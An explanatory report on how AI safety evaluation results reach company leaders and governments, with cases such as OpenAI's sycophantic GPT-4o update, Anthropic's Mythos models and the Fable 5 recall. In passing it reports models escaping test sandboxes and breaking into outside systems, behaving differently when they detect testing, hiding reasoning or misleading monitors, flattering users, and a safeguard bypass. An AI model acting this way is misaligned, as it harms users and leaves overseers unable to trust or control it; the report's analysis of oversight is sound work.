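# How executives and policymakers receive, understand and act on AI safety evaluation results

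## What does an AI safety evaluation find, and what must happen before anyone acts on it?

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an advanced AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. AI companies run these tests on their own models. Government bodies also run them, including the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, the testing centre in the US Commerce Department, as do independent organisations such as the nonprofit METR. The people who run the tests rarely decide what happens next. Executives, board members, officials and legislators make those decisions, and most of them never see the raw results but work from a report, a slide or a conversation. How they interpret the results can matter a great deal, because companies and governments partly rely on evaluations when they make highly consequential decisions about releasing models,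 as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### What the tests measure

Tests of ability check whether a model can do something dangerous. Anthropic tested how many of 1,829 already public software vulnerabilities its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, could rediscover. The model found 89.6% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

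Tests of behaviour measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. For the same release, Anthropic built more than 1,800 scenarios inside a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) that it had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios.

Tests of safeguards measure how hard a model's protections are to bypass. UK AISI's testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general method of defeating a model's safety rules. Computer Weekly reported that the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The British government's announcement of the same findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that every system could still be bypassed in some way.

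Evaluation results come in different units, and a high number can be good or bad news depending on who reads it. A model that finds 89.6% of known software bugs is useful to both attackers and defenders. In the article that reported this figure, a Mozilla engineer praised the model for helping to make Firefox more secure.

### From a score to a judgement of risk

Testers measure proxies for danger rather than danger itself, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in a guide for policymakers. To test for biological risk, for example, they check whether the model gives sound laboratory instructions, or whether volunteers plan an attack faster with it than without it. To judge the real-world risk from these results, someone has to work out who would use the model to cause harm, what stops them today, and whether the model removes that obstacle. The UK AI Security Institute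 (AISI) calls this risk modelling, and its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) says test results cannot be turned into risk assessments without it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still describes the link between results and real-world harm as difficult to establish.

The reasoning behind a verdict can be long. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the verdict on misalignment (roughly, a model acting against its developers' intentions) rests on eight claims. One is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that catastrophic harm from a pervasive fault nobody has noticed is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. These likelihoods are given in words rather than numbers, which is normal for the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the published safety policies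 of 12 companies and found none that gave probability or severity scores for its risk models.

Test scores and overall judgements of risk can even move in opposite directions. Anthropic put the risk from misalignment at "very low" when it released Mythos 5 in June 2026. It raised this to "low" with Mythos 5.1 in September, citing its greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests, and kept it at "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November. Yet according to figures the company gave in November, the share of sandbox scenarios in which the model reached outside the sandbox fell from 39% to 21% to 3.1% across the three models. These results are compatible because the overall judgement draws on more than one test, and because the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model might do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes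 the second point about risk evaluations in general.

Outsiders can find the step hard to check. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the November system card, the company's public report of a model's evaluations and its own conclusions. He called the company's marginal risk assessments "a function of vibes" and wanted to know what higher score would have crossed its threshold for biological risk. He also thought the method mostly led to good decisions.

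### Received, understood, believed, acted on

A result makes a difference only if someone with the power to act on it receives it, understands it, believes it and then acts. The process can fail at any of these steps.

Evidence from a safety evaluation may never reach anyone who can act on it. During several cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems because a misconfiguration had left the supposedly sealed tests connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. The search had missed a batch of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. The batch contained a fourth incident from January, so the evidence had existed for some seven months before anyone who could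 act on it knew.

An evaluation result may reach its readers and still leave the wrong impression. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 runs to more than 300 pages, with a two-page summary at the front. When the company published it on June 9, the summary gave the alignment risk as "low", while the full assessment gave it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on June 25. For those 16 days, anyone who read only the summary saw a higher risk rating than the one the company had reached.

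A recipient may understand a result and still not believe it, sometimes with good reason. AI models increasingly detect when they are being tested. By Anthropic's own scoring, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and this affected a real choice, in 43% of the transcripts from one behavioural audit. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company offered little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, it is hard to know how far to trust a reassuring figure such as the 3.1%.

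Even a result that the recipient believes may change nothing. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts from AI companies, testing firms, universities and civil society. The experts reported that evaluations did not always lead to meaningful changes in company practice or release decisions. The interviews took place in early 2024, before most of the current testing arrangements existed.

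The sequence is a simplification that Carol Weiss, a Harvard scholar who spent much of her career studying how governments use research, would have distrusted. In *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address to professional evaluators of social programmes, she complained that they wrote as if for a "benevolent despot" who would listen to the findings and put them into practice. She argued that most decisions come out of bargaining between people with different interests, or build up from small steps in many offices until there is a course of action that nobody remembers choosing. On that view, there is a separate sequence for each person involved, and these sequences may fail at different steps.

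### Three uses of evidence

Acting on a result can also mean different things. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) describes Weiss's classification, which scholars still use. In instrumental use, people apply a finding directly to a decision. In conceptual use, the finding changes how they think about a problem, though they may have no decision to make. In tactical use, they cite the finding to support a position, often one they already hold, or to attack one.

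Some AI safety evaluation results have been used instrumentally. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, as Bengio and colleagues report. That uncertainty was enough to change what the companies did. Conceptual use is harder to identify, but some results seem suited to it. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI models succeeded at apprentice-level hacking tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. A minister who reads this has no specific decision to make, but she may think differently about next year's budget. A company would be using a result as justification if it fixed its launch date in the spring and then quoted a reassuring test score in the summer to defend that decision.

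Outside AI, officials seem to use research mainly "to orient themselves to problems", as Weiss wrote in 1977 (quoted by Conaway). A long-running study of US federal policymakers, described in the William T. Grant Foundation's *One more take on the conceptual use of research evidence*, suggests the same. Research is unlikely to be used directly in a decision because many conditions must hold at once. Weiss listed them in a 1979 paper, summarised in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*: a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, a question that depends on information, and clear findings that arrive in time and do not conflict with strong political interests.

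A release decision at an AI company meets more of these conditions than most public policy decisions do. It has a date, a fairly small group in charge and a specific question about the model. But clear findings are less common, and the company has a financial stake in the launch.

In practice, these uses are hard to tell apart. The National Research Council doubts that even the people involved could say exactly how they used a piece of evidence. The order of events is therefore often the best clue, since a result cannot have caused a decision that came before it. Using evidence to justify a decision still has some value. The council points out that when policymakers argue from evidence, their opponents find it harder to ignore that evidence or leave it unchallenged. A company that defends a release with test scores likewise invites people to look at the scores.

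### Twelve tasks out of forty

A hypothetical case shows how much information can be lost before a decision is made. A company tests a new model on 40 tasks chosen to represent a dangerous ability, and the model completes 12 of them, or 30%. The company has promised to take specified measures if a model reaches 50%, its capability threshold. The testers suspect under-elicitation, meaning that the test failed to bring out the model's full ability and the score is too low.

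Forty tasks is a small sample, so the 30% score would be uncertain even if the test had worked perfectly. A standard measure of this uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval, which here runs from about 18% to 45%. It contains every true success rate *p* for which a score of 30% would be unsurprising, meaning within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, where the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/40). At a true rate of 45%, the standard error is just under 8 percentage points, so 1.96 standard errors is about 15 points, and 45% minus 15 points is 30%. At a true rate of 50%, a score of 30% would be about two and a half standard errors too low, so a model at the 50% threshold would be unlikely to score this badly by chance.

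But the interval accounts only for random sampling error. It is valid only if the 40 tasks are a fair sample and the model showed what it could do, and the testers doubt the second assumption. Eight more completed tasks would have brought the score to 20 out of 40, right at the threshold. Nobody can calculate from a score of 12 out of 40 whether the model would have completed those eight with better prompts or software tools.

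In a written briefing all this fits into a paragraph:

> The model completed 12 of 40 tasks (30%), below our threshold of 50%. Allowing for the small number of tasks, its true success rate on this test is probably between 18% and 45%. The testers suspect the test did not bring out the model's full ability, so the real figure could be higher and might reach the threshold.

Someone turns the paragraph into a slide:

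> Dangerous-ability test: 30% (threshold: 50%). Status: below threshold. Elicitation may be incomplete.

And someone who has seen the slide is asked about it in a corridor:

> "It came in under the threshold."

The paragraph leaves out only why the testers are suspicious. The slide omits the number of tasks and the interval, so readers can't tell whether the 30% comes from 40 tasks or 4,000. It also reduces the testers' doubt to four words of jargon, and a newcomer could easily miss that they mean "this number may be too low". The spoken sentence is true, but it keeps the comparison with the threshold and drops every reason to doubt it.

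Summaries of evaluation results lose important caveats only partly because they have to be brief. "It scored under the threshold, but the testers think it can do better" takes a few seconds longer to say than "It scored under the threshold", and it keeps the most important part. Real summaries sometimes do this. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons, and added in the next sentence that the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Leaders do need something short. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) draws on research into how experts talk to lay people to argue that a lone score looks precise but gives decision-makers little guidance, and that what they often need most is a simple gist they can act on. "It scored under the threshold" is also a gist, but it leaves out the testers' view that the model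 can do better.

### What kind of evidence there is

There are three kinds of evidence on what recipients do with results like this one: records of actual AI decisions, experiments on officials in other fields, and laboratory studies of advice. They are listed from most to least directly relevant, which is also roughly the order from weakest to strongest for working out causes.

The records include system cards, incident reports, testimony and interviews. They concern executives and policymakers making decisions with real money and risks at stake. But each decision happens only once, so nobody can see what the same board would have done if it had been shown a different slide. Companies also write many of the records themselves, and outside checks are rare even for ordinary test scores. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 100,000 published results on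 5,816 AI models, covering benchmarks of all sorts. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result.

In experiments on officials, researchers give serving officials different versions of the same briefing at random and compare the answers. If the answers differ by more than chance would allow, the version made the difference. Findings about reading should carry over to AI fairly well, because a person who misreads a range in a briefing on flood defences will probably misread one in a briefing on cyberattacks. Findings about what officials then decide are a riskier import. An imaginary decision has no launch date and no competitor, and few of the participants run companies. AI results also go stale unusually fast. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI models can complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate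 was 4.7 months, and two later models then beat both trends, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

Laboratory studies of advice are the type of evidence least like a real board decision. In the usual design, a volunteer, often a student, estimates some quantity, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. Researchers calculate how much weight the volunteer gave the advice by dividing the distance between the first and final answers by the distance between the first answer and the advice. Someone who starts at 20%, hears 60% and ends at 30% has moved 10 of a possible 40 points, which is a weight of 0.25. The measure is exact, and the experimenter can change one thing at a time, such as how confident the adviser sounds. But the volunteers have little to lose, and the questions usually have known answers, whereas nobody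 can look up the true danger of a new AI model. These studies can suggest why a board might discount a tester's warning, but finding out whether any board has done so requires records of actual decisions.

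## How do evaluation results reach the leaders of AI companies, and what have they done with them?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy for handling dangerous abilities in their models. These policies are the best public guide to how a result gets from the testers to the person who decides on a release, but they describe what the companies intend to do and don't record what happened before any particular launch.

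The main documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, the version that took effect in July), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models. OpenAI's is the oldest, and the company was rewriting it by August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It still matters because the company's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy laws in California and the EU, refers readers to it for the details of who decides on releases.

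| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the assessment | In-house experts | Unnamed staff | Unnamed staff, with outside experts "as needed" |
| Who reviews it | Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers |
| Who decides | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The CEO, or someone the CEO designates | "The appropriate governance function" |
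| What the board sees | The decision, the assessment and colleagues' comments, usually after approval | "Visibility into processes", and any reports it asks for | Not stated |

### What the policies leave open

Anthropic's procedure passes on the most evidence with the result. Its experts draft a Risk Report covering all the company's public models and some internal ones, and colleagues criticise the draft. Their comments go with the report to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The two judge whether the assessment is adequate and decide what to do about the models. If the model that completed 12 of 40 tasks were Anthropic's, a tester who thought the score was too low but couldn't get that into the draft could still put it in the comments, which the CEO should receive.

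Once the two have made their decision, the same papers go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic set up to keep the company to its mission. The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as an additional commitment for special cases. In April 2026 Anthropic promised the trust regular briefings and allowed it to request an outside review (Anthropic, 2026).

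But Risk Reports appear only every three to six months, so a model can launch between two of them. If a new public model is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analysed, the company promises to publish a separate analysis. The policy does not require these analyses to go through the same sequence of drafting, criticism and approval as Risk Reports. It also has no rule for resolving disagreements between the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

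At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews evaluation results and advises the CEO. It receives a Capabilities Report, which contains the test results and any "noteworthy observations" that affect how to interpret them. The testers' suspicion about the 12 out of 40 should be included there. The group could then ask for deeper research, or conclude that the model is below the threshold and recommend doing nothing more. It sends the CEO its recommendation and reasons, but it is unclear whether the CEO also receives the Capabilities Report, so the CEO may not see the evidence itself.

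The group also has less power than its position suggests. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms and can make decisions without it. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* (2025) pointed out that the framework does not identify the members.

OpenAI's board has more formal power than the advisory group. It can reverse a decision, and according to OpenAI (2025) its Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. Sam Altman, the CEO, left the committee, which oversees his release decisions, in 2024. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) adds that, under agreements with two state attorneys general, directors may consider only the company's mission in safety decisions, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee can use these powers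 only if it hears about a problem in time. It can demand any report, but the framework does not require anyone to tell it that the CEO has overruled the advisory group.

Google's framework gives outsiders the least information about governance. A model that reaches one of the framework's capability thresholds can launch only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk, but the framework does not identify that function. Its governance section is one short paragraph, which an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls thin. In a separate report on responsible AI, Google (2026) names a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, which approves model releases, and a council on artificial general intelligence that includes directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. How these bodies relate to the framework's "governance function" is unclear.

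Under Google's rules, a model that stays below every threshold automatically counts as an acceptable risk. The specialists who decide whether a score of 12 out of 40 is really below the threshold would therefore largely determine whether the risk is accepted. They can act on a suspicion because Google also sets "alert thresholds", early-warning levels that may be based on expert judgement as well as test scores.

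None of the three procedures specifies how long the briefing should be, whether it must give a range as well as a score, or how much time the decision-maker should have to read it. A company could follow its policy exactly, and its CEO might still hear only that the model "came in under the threshold".

The procedures also depend on the people who write the assessments, and outsiders can't always find out who those people are. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

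### The sycophantic update of April 2025

The most detailed public account of a company weighing conflicting results is OpenAI's post-mortem *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025. It concerns an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI rolled out on April 24 and 25. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, but also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI soon withdrew the update.

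Most of the results supported release. OpenAI's automated tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. The company had also given the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, and their ratings, preferences and usage suggested that they liked it. The safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users, and no test in the launch process measured sycophancy.

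OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, in sessions it calls "vibe checks". Some testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, although staff had been discussing it as a risk for some time. Some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style.

The company says it then had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", despite positive test results and user feedback. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and now calls that decision "the wrong call".

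Framing the question this way makes the testers' case look weaker than it was, because it weighs a few vague impressions against many good scores as if both were evidence about the same thing. A good score in mathematics or coding is no reason to doubt a tester who finds the model's manner odd. Someone could have asked which tests would have come out badly if the testers were right. According to the post-mortem, the automated tests were not broad or deep enough to catch the problem, and the A/B tests lacked the right signals to show it.

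The A/B test results may even have been misleading, because a model could do well on the test by flattering users. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and it says that such feedback can favour more agreeable answers. Its A/B tests include the same kind of ratings among their measures.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an update has a 20% chance of being too sycophantic before the A/B test, and users like 80% of sycophantic updates and 60% of the others. Out of 100 updates, users would like 16 of the 20 sycophantic ones and 48 of the other 80. Sycophantic updates would then make up 16 of the 64 popular ones, or 25%. A good test result would therefore raise the chance of a problem from 20% to 25%, while everyone in the meeting would take it as reassurance.

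OpenAI quickly reversed the decision because of evidence from real users after the launch. Staff spent the weekend watching how people used the model, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

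The company also promised to change how it decides whether to launch a model. Deception, unreliability or personality problems could now block a launch, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was indirect or came from testers' impressions. The company would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It would also explain the known limitations of smaller updates when announcing them.

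These changes affect how much weight testers' evidence gets more than how it reaches the company's leaders. In its post-mortem, OpenAI wrote "we decided" without identifying who decided. It also did not disclose how many testers had doubts, or whether the people who approved the launch read the testers' comments or heard a summary. The Safety Advisory Group may not have reviewed the update, since OpenAI's framework covers incremental updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large jump in ability. This case was also chosen with hindsight. Testers may often find a new model slightly off when nothing much is wrong, and a company that halted a launch for every such remark would release very little. To judge how seriously to take the remark, leaders would need a record of how often earlier ones had turned out to be right.

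### Holding models back

A year later, in April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release after tests whose results were much easier to interpret. The model had found many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including major operating systems and web browsers, and had turned some of them into working attacks. Anthropic offered access to a limited group of technology companies and organisations that maintain important software, through Project Glasswing. It explained that attackers could do great damage with the same abilities and that defenders needed a head start. According to the model's system card, the Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the decision to withhold the model.

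Anthropic's leaders acted on an evaluation result even though their own written rules would have let them go ahead, which suggests that companies sometimes hold back when no policy forces them to. The result was also unusually easy to explain to executives. An executive who doubts that a model can break into a browser can ask an engineer to demonstrate it, but no such demonstration was available for a model that felt slightly off. Still, the two cases differ in too many other ways to show that the form of the evidence explains why leaders responded differently. They involve different companies, a year apart, and the possible harm from Mythos Preview was much more dramatic. Anthropic has also acted on much less certain results. In May 2025, it added safeguards to a model without having established that the model needed them.

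Anthropic also had an option between releasing the model to the public and shelving it. Limited access let the company use the model, work with important customers and show the world what it had built. These benefits don't make the safety explanation false, but they mean Anthropic gave up less than it would have by shelving the model. Nobody outside the company can tell what its leaders would have done if shelving had been the only safe option.

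OpenAI's leaders have also paused work after a worrying evaluation result. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Internal evaluations then suggested that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in the company's framework. On August 7, OpenAI said it was pausing internal work on Astra until it met stricter security requirements. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, was still on hold on August 18, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the Critical level and would need stronger safeguards.

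It is hard to say how much of this the evaluation caused, because the test result arrived within weeks of a real break-in that had embarrassed the company, and either might have been enough. The cause of the broader pause that followed is also hard to establish. RBC-Ukraine, drawing on the company's own account, reported that in September OpenAI stopped training and testing its most powerful models to concentrate on safety, despite the harm to its competitive position. That account is good evidence that work stopped, but weaker evidence about which results, if any, persuaded the leaders to stop it.

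### What insiders said in autumn 2026

Company announcements present decisions as leaders wish to explain them, and staff sometimes describe the same companies very differently. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

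Robinson's criticism is worth taking seriously because the person in charge of the safety reports is well placed to see how test results become public conclusions. But a broken culture could mean, for example, that leaders ignore warnings, that staff have too little time to test, or that the company treats its safety teams badly. The remark doesn't mention a specific result that leaders saw and dismissed. OpenAI's reply is just as general. The company could point to its pause of major work that summer as an example of slowing down, but a company can do that and still have the problems Robinson complained of.

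On November 24, Mills (2026) reported concerns from more than two dozen sources in an Axios article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The sources said that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some models had reportedly hidden their reasoning in tests or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. According to IBTimes UK's summary of the findings, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, these models had been difficult and sometimes impossible to control during testing.

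Some sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

In response, OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Anthropic's first point is fair, because one of the OpenAI models involved in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased, and a decision not to launch it would have left that danger in place. Leaders also have to decide who may use a model inside the company, what it can connect to and whether to keep training it, and launch reviews come too late for some of those decisions.

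The allegation most relevant to how results reach leaders is also the least well supported. Several employees reportedly said that their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), a secondhand summary of the Axios report. More than one outlet repeated a related claim, that some staff feared executives would put profit before safety. Better briefings might help an executive who doesn't know how bad the results are, but they would do little to change the mind of one who knows and wants to launch anyway.

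The leaders' public statements suggest that they are aware of the danger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wrote in September that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits across the industry. An executive who sincerely holds such views can still misjudge a particular model, or approve the next launch because competitors have not slowed down. The two dozen staff who spoke to Axios may be unrepresentative, because they are a small part of two companies with thousands of employees, and worried people have more reason to contact a journalist than satisfied ones.

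### The delays nobody hears about

These cases show that leaders sometimes override experts' doubts and sometimes hold a model back when no rule requires it. We can't tell from them how often either happens, because companies choose most of what the public learns and some decisions never become public.

Two companies can have the same public record even if one acts on far more of its testers' warnings than the other. Suppose testers at each company gave ten serious warnings last year. The first company's leaders delayed eight releases and announced one of the delays. They went ahead with the other two releases, and one failed publicly. The second company's leaders delayed one release and announced the delay. They went ahead with the other nine, and one failed publicly. Outsiders would see one announced delay and one failure at each company, even though the first acted on 80% of its warnings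 and the second on 10%.

Companies have reasons to keep a delay quiet, since announcing one can alert competitors to what is coming, disappoint investors and invite questions about the model. Some delays become public only through a passing mention. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which covered the Axios report, reported that Anthropic had postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for a recent model to strengthen security. There may be many more such delays or hardly any.

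The failures that become public are also a selected sample. OpenAI had to explain the sycophantic update because millions of people could see the problem. If its leaders had overruled testers about a flaw that users never noticed, OpenAI would not have published a post-mortem. Public failures therefore overrepresent warnings that turned out to be right, so a collection of them will make testers look wiser and executives more reckless than a complete list of decisions would.

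Some of the records needed for such a list should already exist. OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach its Safety Advisory Group and the group's decisions and reasoning. It also promises to publish its reasons for major deployment decisions, but not what the group recommended. Anthropic shares staff comments on each Risk Report with its board, and about once a year it commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether its decisions were good. Evaluators who now work inside some of the companies may get to see more. If OpenAI published even a yearly count of how often the advisory group urged caution and how often the CEO went ahead anyway, outsiders would learn more about its decisions than they would from another post-mortem.

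## How do evaluation results reach governments, and what have officials done with them?

Governments see some of the evaluation results that companies keep from the public, and a few government offices run tests of their own. What an official can do with a result depends on which office receives it. These were the main channels in late 2026:

| Channel | Who reads the result | What they can do about it |
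|---|---|---|
| CAISI's tests | CAISI's staff and specialists from other US agencies | Advise the company and the rest of the government |
| The confidential US review | Security agencies and other officials with clearance | Ask the company to delay or limit a release |
| UK AISI's tests | The developer, the prime minister's AI adviser and British security agencies | Advise, and tell the developer about weaknesses |
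| Reports under EU law | The European Commission's AI Office | Demand information, test the model, restrict its sale and fine the company |
| Reports under Californian law | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Monitor risks, while the attorney general can sue a company that breaks the reporting rules |

### Who reads the results

Companies give CAISI early access to their models under voluntary agreements. When CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can measure what the model itself can do. Specialists from other agencies take part and give feedback through a taskforce CAISI runs. The results therefore reach people who understand them, but nobody in the government or at the companies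 is legally required to act on them, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, and by November it had asked staff at the center, now called CAISSI, to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a separate, voluntary review. A company can give the government up to 30 days' access to a "covered frontier model" before other trusted partners get it, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying, makes the final decision on which models are covered. That decision relies on classified tests of hacking ability, so a model with alarming results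 on biological weapons might not qualify. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

The White House finalised the framework's details in August and kept them confidential. They were still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News (2026), and on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Some details leaked to Axios. According to a second-hand account in The Blaze, *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI — but they're classified* (2026), the review applies only to closed models (those whose developers don't release them for download), and the company's own staff can make only limited use of a new model during the 30 days.

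UK AISI has no power to block a model either, but its staff are closer to decision-makers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. Developers also receive UK AISI's findings directly. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none credited to CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer, or it may have reported them privately.

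European officials have much stronger powers. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Companies that have signed the Act's code of practice send the AI Office a report on each of these models that gives the evaluation results and the company's reasons for accepting the remaining risk. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

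California relies more on disclosure. When large developers release a new frontier model, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires them to publish a report that includes a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Launch reviews can miss these risks. The office cannot stop a company from using or releasing a model.

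If an official at the AI Office suspected that testers hadn't brought out the full ability of the model that completed 12 of 40 tasks, she could demand more details or have the model tested again. CAISI and UK AISI could run their own tests only with the company's cooperation. An official in California would have the company's summary and no power to order a test.

### Fable 5, from launch to recall

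In the best-documented case of a government acting on a test result, the decisive result came by telephone from the head of another company.

Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic invited the US government, UK AISI and private organisations to attack the model's safeguards. They and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours in total doing so, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak. The government had also approved the launch, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), but this claim rests on one unnamed person close to Anthropic.

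On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, for defending computer systems. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had its researchers test Fable 5, and they soon found a way past some of its safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

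On Thursday, June 11, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told White House officials about the finding. They encouraged him to speak to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and he did so the same day. Accounts differ on whether officials learned of the problem by chance or were already looking for problems. Two people familiar with Amazon told Nolan that Jassy had brought it up during a call about something else. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* reports that a source told Politico the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. By Nolan's account, Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading companies' models. The order that followed applied only to Anthropic's models.

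On Friday, June 12, Bessent met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other senior officials to decide what to do. They then tried to reach Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Officials told Politico they first heard he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic called "absolutely false". A person close to the company said officials first contacted Amodei around noon, and he joined the discussions about 75 minutes later. He had three calls with officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and argued that they had misunderstood the finding.

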